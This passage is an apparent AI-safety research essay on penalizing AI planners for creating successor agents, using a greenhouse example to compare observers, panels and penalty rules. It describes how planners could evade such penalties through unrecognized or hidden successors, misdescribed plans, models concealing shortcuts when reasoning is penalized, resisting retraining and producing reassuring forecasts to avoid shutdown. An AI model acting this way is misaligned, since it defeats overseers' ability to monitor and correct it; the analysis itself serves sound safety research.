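A stronger auditor has more computing power than the planner or the staff. It could find agents that everyone else overlooks, such as a copy of the planner left running on another machine, and it would seldom penalize a harmless device just for being unfamiliar. But it may understand a dangerous successor too well to score it as an agent. Weaker observers could not check all of the auditor's reasoning, but they could compare its forecasts with what later happened.

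A panel draws on the knowledge of all its members. Outsiders can partly check it by comparing the members with each other, but which agents it misses and which harmless systems it penalizes depend on how the designer combines the members' scores.

### Three observers in the greenhouse

These greenhouse numbers are made up and replace the earlier ones. Plan A (the timer) is worth 5 points, plan B (the thermostat) 9, and plan C (the relearning controller) 13. The penalty weight λ is 10. All the observers use the same frame and give the timer an agency score of 0.

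| Observer | Agency score, B | Agency score, C | A after penalty | B after penalty | C after penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' staff | 0.6 | 0.95 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | A |
| Planner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Stronger auditor | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 | 8.8 | 11 | C |

The observers' scores select different plans, and a small difference in knowledge could explain this. Suppose the scores come from the agents-and-devices test with equal priors, and the observers' goal mixtures predict equally well. If the auditor's device model predicts only about 6 bits better than the staff's, the controller's score falls from 0.95 to 0.2.

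We can't tell from the scores whether the staff are penalizing their own unfamiliarity with the equipment or the auditor is approving a controller that it can predict but the staff cannot stop. In the first case, the greenhouse gives up 8 points with no benefit.

Adjusting λ does not make the observers interchangeable. If λ were 8, the staff would choose plan C, which would score 5.4 points against 5 for A and 4.2 for B. A modest change in λ would therefore move them from the timer to the relearning controller, and no value of λ would make them choose the thermostat. The auditor would choose the timer only if λ were above 200.

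### Combining the scores

If the three observers form a panel, the choice depends on the rule for combining their scores:

| Rule | Agency score, B | Agency score, C | B after penalty | C after penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.5 | A |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.70 | 8.0 | 6.0 | B |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.617 | 6.6 | 6.83 | C |
| Lowest score | 0.02 | 0.20 | 8.8 | 11.0 | C |

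Taking the highest score protects against blind spots, because a successor escapes the penalty only if every member misses it. But it also lets the member most prone to false alarms set the penalty. If 20 observers each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless gadget for an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Taking the lowest score protects useful plans from such false alarms, since the penalty is removed if even one member can explain the gadget mechanically. But it is also removed if one member misses a dangerous successor. If each of the 20 observers has an independent 5 percent chance of missing it, the chance that at least one does is again 64 percent. In a panel with a strong auditor, the auditor's score would often be the lowest, and the other members' scores would then not affect the penalty.

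With the mean, no member of a panel of three can change a plan's penalty by more than 3.3 points. This limits the influence of a confused or compromised observer, but it also weakens a justified warning. Here the staff could not prevent plan C even by raising their score for it to the maximum of 1.

The mean also depends on who sits on the panel. Adding a second copy of the planner's model would change the choice to B, by 6.95 points to 6.63. Adding four more members who agreed with the staff would change it to A. Five people with the same training may not merit being counted as five observers, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

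The median is less sensitive to extreme scores, but in a panel of three, any two members who make the same mistake can determine it.

Using the highest score seems best if a mistake would be irreversible and the safer plan scores almost as well on the task. For a greenhouse where the staff can unplug everything, giving up 8 of 13 points looks excessive. When observers give the same controller scores as different as 0.2 and 0.95, somebody should probably inspect the plan before the planner carries it out, although this may take too long for thousands of plans.

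### Starting from the harm

A designer could look for a reason to prefer one view instead of combining every available one. The reason might come from the harm the penalty is meant to prevent, in which case the frame should consist of variables people care about. Kenton and colleagues give similar advice for causal models, recommending variables that are either valuable in themselves or means by which an agent could exert influence. For a system that recommends online content, they suggest the content it selects and the users' preferences. For the greenhouse, the variables might include the temperature around the plants, the fuel bill and whether the staff's off switch works.

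This accepts that an observer's purpose affects the result. A commenter on jbkjr's essay says that the agent an observer infers from a person's behavior also depends partly on what the observer hopes to get from the model. The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues makes the idea precise, because the observer calculates it for a chosen set of target variables T. A gadget that affected only things nobody cared about would then incur no penalty.

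The objection is that people can list only the harms they have thought of, and the score can miss a goal that concerns anything else, such as computing time on the growers' servers. Adding variables helps, because the score is the maximum over all utility functions of the targets. Any utility function over T is also a utility function over a longer list, one that happens to ignore the additions. So if S is the set of added variables and D the system's decisions:

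**MEG_{T∪S}(D) ≥ MEG_T(D)**

Adding variables to the list therefore never lowers a score, but it can raise the scores of harmless systems. If the list includes servers, an ordinary backup program that reserves storage every night may look goal-directed. The designer has to stop somewhere, and choosing where again means guessing which harms are likely.

Starting from the harm also settles only what to measure, not whose forecast to use.

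### Starting from the people who have to correct the system

The right observer could instead be whoever is responsible for the successor, meaning whoever will have to predict and correct it. *Vingean Agency*, an essay about agents smarter than their observers, gives a reason. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He cannot predict her moves, but he can predict that they will serve her goals at least as well as any plan he could think of. If Bob becomes smarter than Alice and can work out her moves himself, he no longer needs to think about her this way.

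*Relative Abstracted Agency* also defines agency relative to a modeler with reasonable but limited efficiency. At one end of its spectrum, the modeler predicts outcomes from the target's goals but predicts little about the path to them. At the other end, it simulates the target.

The staff would know what the relearning controller was aiming at but not what it would do next, so they would find it hard to step in at the right moment. Their high score for the controller then reflects this difficulty and is not an error for the auditor to correct.

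Kenton and colleagues show how correction could become part of the frame. They analyze a system whose decisions a human can override, so its decisions affect the world only through the actions that take effect. The best decision rule generally depends on how the override works, and the causal procedure records this dependence as an arrow. For example, if a gardener turned the heater down at six every evening, the relearning controller might learn to overheat the greenhouse at five. An observer could test for this by changing the override in a simulation and checking whether the controller's decision rule changes.

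The main objection is that predicting a system and correcting it are different abilities. If the staff knew exactly when and how the controller would lock them out of the heating system, they would not need to think of it as an agent, and their score would be low, but they would still be unable to get back in. They might also be unable to predict a chess program's next move, yet able to switch it off at any time. Teaching the staff how the controller worked, but not how to stop it, could therefore lower the penalty without making the successor any safer.

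Shah raised a different problem, which is that even if goals have predicted a system well in every situation so far, this does not explain why they should do so in new situations, which are the ones the worry about AI concerns. jbkjr replied that an observer can require a model that also works in new situations, which takes further assumptions about how the system thinks and learns, and Shah agreed. The staff are unlikely to know enough about the controller to make those assumptions well, but the auditor may.

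A designer could therefore use both observers. The auditor would forecast what the successor would do, including in situations the staff had never seen, and the test would measure how well the staff could predict and stop that behavior. In the penalty formula, M would be the auditor's world model, while the calculation of a_F would use the staff's priors and computing limits. This seems better than using either observer alone, because the auditor's knowledge would improve the forecast without lowering the agency score. The designer would still need an honest auditor and an accurate model of what the staff know and can do.

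### A universal prior and the physicalist proposal

A more ambitious approach would give every observer the same universal prior, such as the Solomonoff prior. Orseau and colleagues note that the prior's initial weights quickly lose influence as the record of a system's behavior grows. This doesn't help when calculating a penalty for a successor that exists only in a plan, because it has no record yet.

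Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that the usual ideal learner has another problem, because it describes the world in terms of its own sensor readings. "Every camera pixel is black" is a simple event for this learner, so it takes seriously the hypothesis that physics changes once every pixel goes black, even if somebody has only thrown a towel over the camera. Their alternative describes the universe from outside and gives the observer no special place in it. Each hypothesis combines a belief about the physical world with a belief about what computer programs output. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the observer plans for the worst distribution in the set.

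A calculation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 0, and the observer has no idea which. The probability that the greenhouse is warm in the morning is 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 that the program is not running.

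Kosoy and Appel also define the intelligence of a program G:

**g = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[ L(π) ≤ L(G) ]**

L is the expected loss, a measure of how badly things go, and π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ. The score g is high if few random policies do as well as the program. If one in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits.

Vanessa Kosoy based an alignment proposal called PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") on this theory. An AI would search its world model for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It would identify its human user among them, infer what the user wanted before the AI existed, and pursue that. It would infer this goal by looking for a utility function that is simple and that the user's behavior serves unusually well. A tentative formula for this subtracts the length of the function's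 description from g. Kosoy later renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) still described it as hypothesized.

PreDCA is meant to detect the agents that made the AI possible, and it excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does, such as a successor. A penalty would need a detector that does the reverse and picks out the agents PreDCA excludes.

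The result would still depend on the observer, because the definition of g requires a baseline, a prior over hypotheses and a loss function. If the baseline already favored good heating policies, so that one in 8 random policies did as well as the program, g would be 3 bits instead of 10. Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both the baseline and the hypotheses, but which policies are simple depends on the programming language. Kosoy calls finding the "ultimate prior" a big open problem.

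The test's result also depends on what the observer knows about programs. Kosoy explains that the test works only if the observer is uncertain about the output, so the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. An observer who had already worked out everything the successor's program outputs would therefore find that program running under all three greenhouse plans, including the timer.

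A more serious problem for a penalty is that the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it is not, because a closer look might always reveal some small feature of the world that depends on the program. Kosoy and Appel conclude that running more programs in the universe should never increase a physicalist agent's loss. Kosoy considers the apparent conflict between this "monotonicity principle" and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

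An agent-creation penalty violates the principle because it lowers a plan's score for running one more program. Suppose a designer added a loss of 10 for running the successor. The worst-case calculation could not rule out the successor running under any of the plans, so it would subtract 10 points from each. Plans A, B and C would score −5, −1 and 3, and the planner would install the relearning controller, as it would without the penalty.

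The designer might avoid this by keeping the penalty outside the loss function and penalizing only the probability that a program must be running, which is 0.7 in the example above. If the world model became more detailed but otherwise agreed with the old one, this minimum could rise but not fall. That is an advantage over the agents-and-devices test, where a better device model lowers the score. But the minimum applies to any program, including the timer's, so the designer would still have to use g to decide which running programs were agents, and someone would have to choose the baseline and loss function for g.

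## Whether the planner's own model can be trusted

The best argument for letting the planner's own model set the penalty is that nobody else may be able to follow the plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many sensors and other devices to protect a diamond. The system searches through sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are simple enough for people to understand, but a more complicated one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people who saw only the actions and the video could not tell.

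The model that predicts the video is better placed. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody has tampered with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in the model's calculation. The same should hold for many successor agents. A plan to upgrade the greenhouse might have thousands of steps, one of which leaves a self-updating program on a rented server. The staff could easily overlook that step, but a planner that relies on the program to keep the plants warm has to predict what the program will do. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) similarly point out that when a system plans with a predictive model, its belief state contains all the information it uses to plan.

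So the information is probably there. The penalty also needs it to reach the agency score undistorted, which is much harder to ensure.

### Searching for low charges

Any estimate of agency has some error, and a planner that looks for plans with low penalties will tend to find ones whose penalties its model has underestimated. Smith and Winkler studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In a simple example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

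A planner compares far more than three options. Suppose 1,000 plans would each create a successor with a true agency score of 0.6, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty weight λ is 10. Every plan should lose 6 points. On average, the model underestimates the score of the least-penalized plan by about 3.24 standard deviations, so that plan loses only 2.76 points. With a million plans, the average underestimate is 4.86 standard deviations and the lowest penalty averages 1.14 points.

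Sampling at random from the lowest-charged tenth of plans, as a quantilizer might, reduces the problem. The model then underestimates the chosen plan's charge by about 1.75 standard deviations, and the plan loses 4.25 points. The underestimate in standard deviations is φ(z)/q, where q is the fraction the planner samples from, z is the cutoff in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. For q = 0.1, this is 0.1755/0.1. The underestimate hardly changes as the number of plans grows, but it rises to 2.67 standard deviations when the planner samples from the lowest hundredth.

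These numbers assume that all the plans create agents to the same degree. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. With just two plans, the model underestimates the chosen one by 0.56 standard deviations if their true scores are equal, by 0.21 if they are two standard deviations apart, and by 0.06 if they are three apart. The curse therefore does little harm when the planner has only a few plans and one is clearly safer. But with 1,000 dangerous plans, a single plan with a true score of 0.3, half theirs, would lose to the most underestimated of them slightly more than half the time.

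The planner also weighs utility, which reduces the effect. If the expected utilities of the 1,000 plans vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen plan's charge is about 2.3 points too low instead of 3.24. Raising λ restores some of the effect because it gives charges, including their errors, more weight. At λ = 50, the model underestimates the chosen plan's agency by 3.18 standard deviations. That plan's expected utility is also about 1.65 points lower than that of the plan chosen at λ = 10, and it creates just as much of an agent.

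Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods for adjusting the estimates. A simple version moves each score toward the average m of comparable plans:

**adjusted score = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (estimate − m)**

Here τ measures how much the true scores vary and σ measures the size of the errors. In the example, the true scores don't vary, so τ is 0 and every plan loses the full 6 points. This correction works if the designer knows τ and σ, but nobody has a record of the model's past errors on a new kind of successor. If the model estimates its own errors, the search may instead find plans the model is overconfident about.

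### Accurate forecasts with no agents in them

A model can also predict everything correctly in terms that the agency test can't use. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the diamond. A person thinks of it as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The prediction model may have no such categories, only a variable for what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because a program can search the points for the diamond and then check which category its location fits.

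No comparably simple program exists for agents. A model might represent the greenhouse controller as voltages and memory contents, and predict them all correctly, without having a variable for "agent", "goal" or the boundary between the controller and the heater. Someone would still have to choose a frame and run an agency test on the voltages. In their report, Christiano and colleagues at the research organization ARC describe the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

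Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, faced this difficulty when specifying goals. He proposed that an AI system should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model, so the designer has to say what matters before knowing which variables the model will contain. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, such as a description of a man called John Smith and of what it means for him to be healthy, and have the system look for matching structures in the learned model. The system may find no match, or several, and Hibbard accepts that it may then fail or keep learning to try to find a match.

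A missing match is more dangerous in a penalty than in a goal. If a system meant to keep John Smith healthy cannot find him in its model, it does nothing useful, and its designers will investigate. If a planner finds nothing in its model that matches "agent", it works normally and never incurs a penalty. The designer could instead apply the full penalty to anything the test cannot classify, but this might penalize every plan equally if the model's variables are unfamiliar. Hibbard also notes that matches can change as a system continues to learn, so a test that worked when the designer checked it may stop working later.

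### What the model represents and what it reports

A designer could train the model to answer questions instead of searching it for the right variables. Christiano and colleagues consider giving the prediction model a second output, a "reporter" that uses the same internal calculations. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about situations they cannot judge.

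A reporter can do well in this training in two ways. A direct translator puts the model's inferences into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. If the people labeling the examples are always right, the two give the same answers on every training example, so the data cannot determine which one the training produces. If people mislabel 2 percent of the examples, the training favors the human simulator, because it matches every label while the direct translator matches only 98 percent.

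For a penalty, the designer would ask the reporter whether a plan leaves an agent behind, and could train it on timers, thermostats and relearning controllers that somebody installed openly. A direct translator would say that the program on the rented server is an agent. A human simulator would say that there is no agent, because the staff would not have noticed one. With a human simulator, hiding a successor would reduce the penalty as effectively as not creating one. The designer would also lose the reason for using the planner's model, since the simulator would miss whatever the staff miss.

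In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Researchers were still proposing basic approaches nearly five years later. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, language models can estimate whether their answers are likely to be correct, and researchers have recovered information about truth from models' internal activity without labeled answers.

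The paper proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and conditioning it on the level. In use, the model would behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. This could help with successors that a better-informed person would recognize. If no evaluator in training could have detected a successor, the designer has to trust that the model extrapolates correctly, with no answer to check it against.

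### Training on the penalty

So far the penalty has only been used to rank plans. If it is also used to train the planner's model, it can change how the model describes those plans. In the earlier greenhouse example with three observers, the planner's agency score of 0.7 for the relearning controller reduced that plan's total from 13 points to 6, while the thermostat's total fell from 9 to 8.

Training that rewards a higher score could teach the planner to install the thermostat, which raises the score from 6 to 8. Training could also change how the planner's model describes the controller, so that the controller gets an agency score of 0.1, loses only 1 point and scores 12. Changing the description raises the score more than switching to the safer thermostat because the planner keeps the controller's full usefulness. The planner doesn't need to intend any deception, since training reinforces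 whatever raises the score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes something similar in a language model's written reasoning. It reports that a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the text of the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

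Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on LessWrong, states that features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions during the run. The model was therefore probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

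The analogy is close if the penalty depends on the planner's own written account of its plan, because training can then change the account without changing the plan. It is looser if the penalty depends on the model's forecasts. A model that misdescribed the controller might also mispredict the temperature and the fuel bill, and training would discourage those errors if it also rewarded accuracy. Written reasoning has no such check. Google's result also comes from one small run outside any production model, and it concerned shortcuts, so it does not show how often a planner would learn to misdescribe its successors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A designer might use such measurements to test for a tendency to misdescribe successors.

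### Training for prediction only, then freezing

The obvious remedy is to train the world model only for prediction. The model learns by comparing its forecasts with what happens, and neither the penalty nor the planner's success affects the training. Hibbard suggests a schedule along these lines, in which an AI system first learns about its environment and then switches to its real goal, perhaps once its predictions are accurate enough. If it has to keep learning afterwards, it can alternate between learning and pursuing the goal.

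Training for prediction removes the direct incentive to misdescribe successors, but it does not encourage the model to represent things that never show up in its data. Everitt and colleagues make this point about rewards. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If the program on the rented server had no effect on anything the planner's sensors could record, the model could omit the program and still predict perfectly.

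The designer also has to freeze the model before planning starts, because retraining can change what its internal variables mean. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means the successor is an agent, and the penalty is 10 times the first number. Replacing the first model with the second would cut the penalty from 9 points to 1, even though the successor and the belief about it stayed the same.

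A planner that expects to be retrained may also have an incentive to interfere with the retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that a system whose rewards depend on its own beliefs may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, because a changed model would lead it to make different choices later. A planner might therefore resist an update that would raise the penalty on successors it currently scores highly. They propose instead a system that plans as if its current model would guide all its future choices. Such a system has no incentive to influence the updates, provided that its reward function is fixed and its predictive model affects the world only through its own actions.

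Ordinary oversight can violate that last condition. If the staff read the model's forecasts and use them to decide whether to switch the planner off, the forecasts affect the world directly. The planner may then benefit from a model that produces reassuring forecasts.

Freezing the model also preserves its mistakes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that errors in a system's model of its environment cause errors in any utility function based on that model, and recommends updating both as the system gains experience and computing power. A reasonable compromise would be to freeze the model during each round of planning and retrain it between rounds, training it only to predict. After each retraining, the designer could run the agency test on a set of familiar devices to check whether their scores have changed.

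### Charging for modeled states instead of reports

A designer can bypass the reporter by calculating the penalty from the states the model predicts. This follows Hibbard's proposal for utility, which he developed to stop AI systems from deceiving themselves. A system whose utility depends on what its sensors show can increase that utility by tampering with them, but if utility depends on what its model infers about the world, tampering may only deprive it of information.

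In one of his examples, a system scores 1 if its last action matches a variable in its environment and 0 otherwise. It observes the variable through a sensor. The variable can change only every fourth step, so the system predicts it correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The system can also overwrite its sensor reading. Because the score depends on the variable in its model, overwriting the reading would leave the system guessing at every step and lower the average to 0.5. If the score depended on the reading instead, the system could write in the matching value every time and average 1.

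A penalty can create a similar incentive to inspect a controller before installing it. Suppose a supplier offers an unlabeled controller worth 10 points that is equally likely to be a thermostat with an agency score of 0.1 or a relearning controller with a score of 0.7. With λ = 10, the planner expects a penalty of 4 points if it installs the controller without inspecting it. That leaves 6 points, compared with 5 for the timer. If the planner inspects the controller first, it gets 9 points when it finds a thermostat, and otherwise switches to the timer and gets 5. The average is 7, so inspection is worth 1 point. But once the controller is running and the planner has no more decisions to make about it, the penalty gives the planner no reason to keep monitoring it.

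Hibbard demonstrates his approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of systems, and there are counterexamples. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some utility functions over a model's internal states directly favor self-delusion. If the modeled state includes the system's distorted view of its reward, and utility depends on that view, the best state is one in which the system always sees the maximum reward. A penalty would have the same flaw if it depended on a modeled variable such as "the monitoring log lists no agents". The plan would escape the penalty even if the model correctly predicted that somebody would falsify the log. The penalty therefore has to depend on variables that describe the successor itself rather than records about it.

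Everitt and colleagues add that rewards based on beliefs work only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise a system can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They are somewhat optimistic, because a system that has no reason to tamper with its model will keep a stable relationship between its beliefs and the world, so people could in principle learn to interpret them. For a penalty on creating agents, this means finding which of the model's internal states represent agents, and freezing the model at least keeps those representations from changing while researchers look for them.

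None of these measures prevents the planner from searching for low charges. Freezing may even help the search, since a plan that the model undercharges today will get the same low charge tomorrow. A designer could have a second model, with independent errors, score the chosen plan once. In the example with 1,000 plans, the second model would charge the chosen plan the correct 6 points on average.

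The check becomes much weaker if the planner can keep submitting plans. Suppose the designer rejects any plan that the second model penalizes by more than 4 points, and the planner then submits another. If the second model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, each dangerous plan has a 2.3 percent chance of passing. After 100 submissions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 90 percent.

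## How differences between observers become loopholes

A plan is underpenalized if it creates a dangerous successor agent but receives little or no penalty from the scoring model. The optimizer's curse produces some of these plans through random error. But a plan can also be underpenalized without any miscalculation, because the successor doesn't meet the scoring model's definition of "agent".

Identifying such plans takes a second observer, one who tracks the danger. If a_S is the scoring model's agency score and a_D is the second observer's, the set of undercharged plans is:

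**G = {plans with a_D ≥ 0.9 and a_S ≤ 0.2}**

The cutoffs are arbitrary. In the earlier example with three greenhouse observers, the staff gave the relearning controller a score of 0.95 and the stronger auditor gave it 0.2. If the auditor sets the penalty and the staff are right about the danger, installing the controller is an undercharged plan.

If a designer could consult the second observer about every plan, they would let that observer set the penalty. But the second observer may be a slow audit that covers only a few plans, or the people who investigate after something has gone wrong, so the designer usually has to reason about G without a list of its members.

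### Why raising the penalty doesn't help

Suppose a planner has three options: an ordinary plan worth 10 points, a plan worth 15 that creates a successor the scoring model recognizes, and a plan worth 14 that creates a successor it doesn't recognize. The agency scores are 0, 1 and 0.

| Plan | Expected utility | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
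| Recognized successor | 15 | 14.5 | 13 | −85 |
| Unrecognized successor | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Once λ exceeds 1, a maximizer switches from the recognized successor to the unrecognized one. No value of λ makes it choose the ordinary plan, because the unrecognized successor has an agency score of zero, so its penalty is always zero. The planner gives up 1 point of utility by switching, and the designer may be worse off than without the penalty, since the staff would have known to watch the recognized successor.

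Giving the unrecognized successor a small positive agency score doesn't help much. If it scores 0.1, the ordinary plan wins once λ exceeds 40. If the ordinary plan also scores 0.05 because of some harmless gadget, λ has to exceed 80. If the ordinary plan scores 0.1 or more, no value of λ is high enough.

The AI alignment wiki Arbital describes the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When a designer adds a penalty to rule out a strategy, the next-best option may be the most similar strategy that doesn't trigger it. Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behavior probably scored highly. A close variant may therefore score almost as well and be just as dangerous.

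The designer could patch the agency test each time somebody discovers a new kind of successor. If there were only four unrecognized kinds, worth 14, 13, 12 and 11 points, the planner would choose the ordinary plan after four patches. Patching works when the designer finds every loophole worth more than 10 points before it does serious harm.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* suggests keeping AI systems within conservative categories that people have actively whitelisted. An agent-creation penalty could do this by giving an agency score of 1 to anything the observers can't identify as harmless. The unrecognized successor's plan would then score 14 − λ, and the ordinary plan would score higher at any λ above 5. However, this would also penalize harmless plans that involve anything new. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a familiar device, so a successor that resembles one closely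 enough would remain a loophole.

### Armstrong's objections to defining subagents

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that an AI could create a successor that falls just outside any stated definition of a subagent. His best attempt defines subagents as reactive intelligences that can plan. If a meteor were heading for Earth, such a system would divert it, so an event that should have greatly influenced the future would have little effect. An observer could therefore look for agents by checking whether the effects of large disturbances fade away. But an AI trying to create a successor would then program it not to be "reactive" in whatever sense the definition used.

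Armstrong returned to the problem in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), where he calls an imperfect definition "simply an excuse" to create a subagent that gets around it. Suppose a rule requires that an AI would have little further influence if it stopped running. The AI then has a reason to create powerful successors that would carefully reverse their earlier influence if somebody destroyed the AI. These successors would comply with the rule but remain as powerful as ever while the AI was running.

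These arguments rely on examples, and they don't rule out that an imperfect definition could work. In the three-plan example, the definition fails because a successor outside it is worth 14 points. If every such successor were worth less than 10, the planner would choose the ordinary plan despite the gaps in the definition. A designer therefore needs only a definition for which every successor outside it is worth less than the ordinary plan. This is still hard to achieve, because the designer would have to search the possible successors to learn how much the best of them is worth.

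Treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't remove the difficulty. Armstrong imagines an AI called Clippy that wants a paperclip hidden behind one of a hundred doors. Opening one door seals the rest. Clippy will be asleep when somebody announces the location, so it programs a robot to act in its place. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that processes the announcement always succeeds. Armstrong proposes using such differences in success rate to measure how much information the robot processes. Picking the right door out of a hundred takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information.

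Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, but one with a cannon has to know where the guard is. A robot with neither has to bargain with the guard or trick them, which takes far more information processing. A penalty on information processing would therefore be lowest for the robot with the bomb. Armstrong doesn't draw this conclusion, but he expects the approach to fail "without something more".

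His other objection is that outside parties could react to the verdict. He argues that without a definition of "agent", it is hard to protect a rule against cases like an alien on an asteroid who will reshape the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. A plan that passed the test would then cause what the test was meant to prevent.

The alien is far-fetched, but the reaction could be ordinary. Suppose a supplier installs a relearning controller in any greenhouse whose plan has passed as agent-free. Then neither verdict on the timer plan can be correct. If the test passes the plan, the supplier installs the controller, and the plan leads to an agent. If the test fails the plan because of the controller, the supplier never installs it, and the plan leads to no agent.

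A numerical score can be accurate if the supplier reacts to it gradually. For example, if the supplier installs the controller with probability 1 − a, where a is the agency score, then a score of 0.5 is accurate. But if the supplier installs it whenever the score is below 0.5 and never otherwise, no score is accurate. The designer could keep the scores secret from the supplier, though the planner's choice might reveal them.

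In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong had already tried to do without a precise definition by looking for whatever it would be most valuable to know about or change.

### Where the loopholes come from

One source of loopholes is that observers can draw an agent's boundary differently. Armstrong's example of a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate is a problem for any test that scores components separately, because each piece may score 0 even if the whole should score 1. Testing combinations takes a lot of computation, since just 20 components form more than a million possible groups. Armstrong also asks whether a human whom an AI has seduced is a subagent, and whether a virulent meme could make subagents of everyone. A test that allows people inside the boundary will find an agent in nearly every plan that involves staff, while a test that excludes them will miss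 an agent that works partly through people.

Missing variables create loopholes because a score calculated from certain variables has to be the same for any two plans that lead to the same forecast for those variables. Suppose one greenhouse controller only runs the heater, while another runs it identically and also negotiates fuel contracts. If the scoring model represents only the heater and the temperature, the second can't receive a higher penalty than the first. More generally, a dangerous plan receives too small a penalty whenever some harmless, low-scoring plan matches it on every variable in the model.

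The time horizon matters in the same way. If a controller relearns its rule every April and the forecast ends in February, a test based on predicted behavior will give it the same score as the thermostat. Extending the forecast to May would fix this case, but predictions usually get less accurate further into the future.

The creation process can also hide the adaptation that a test is looking for. Suppose a planner installs a frozen policy, which generally isn't an agent under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, and the staff retrain it every summer. The policy and the retraining together adapt to changes in the world, but a test of the policy alone finds no adaptation. The planner hasn't concealed anything, and the staff may think of the retraining as maintenance.

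Computing power is an unusual source of loopholes because too little and too much can both create one. A weak scoring model may have to replace a complicated successor with a rough approximation that shows no sign of a goal. A strong one may predict the successor's mechanism so well that a test comparing goals with mechanisms gives the successor a low score. Adding computing power may therefore close one loophole and open another. The designer can shrink loopholes from the other sources by widening the boundary, tracking more variables, looking further ahead or including the retraining, but these changes cause more false alarms.

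Testing may reveal few of these loopholes before the planner is used. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes for it. If a search space is large and rich enough, some options in it are bound to implement adversarial strategies, and these may appear only under powerful optimization.

If, hypothetically, one plan in a million gets too small a penalty, a designer who tests 1,000 random plans has only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing such a plan. A planner that compares 10 million plans would find about ten on average, and the chance that it finds none is about 1 in 22,000. If the under-penalized plans also score highest, a planner that maximizes its score will choose one.

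### What a quantilizer adds

A quantilizer is less likely to choose such a plan, because it can raise a plan's probability under the base distribution γ by a factor of at most 1/q. A plan a that lies wholly within the top fraction q gets a probability of γ(a)/q.

One plan may straddle the cutoff. Carey proves that its probability can't exceed γ(a)/q either, because it receives only what the plans above it leave over. For example, if the two highest-ranking plans have base probabilities of 0.06 and 0.08, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, not 0.8. Adding up the probabilities of all the undercharged plans gives:

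**Q(G) ≤ γ(G)/q**

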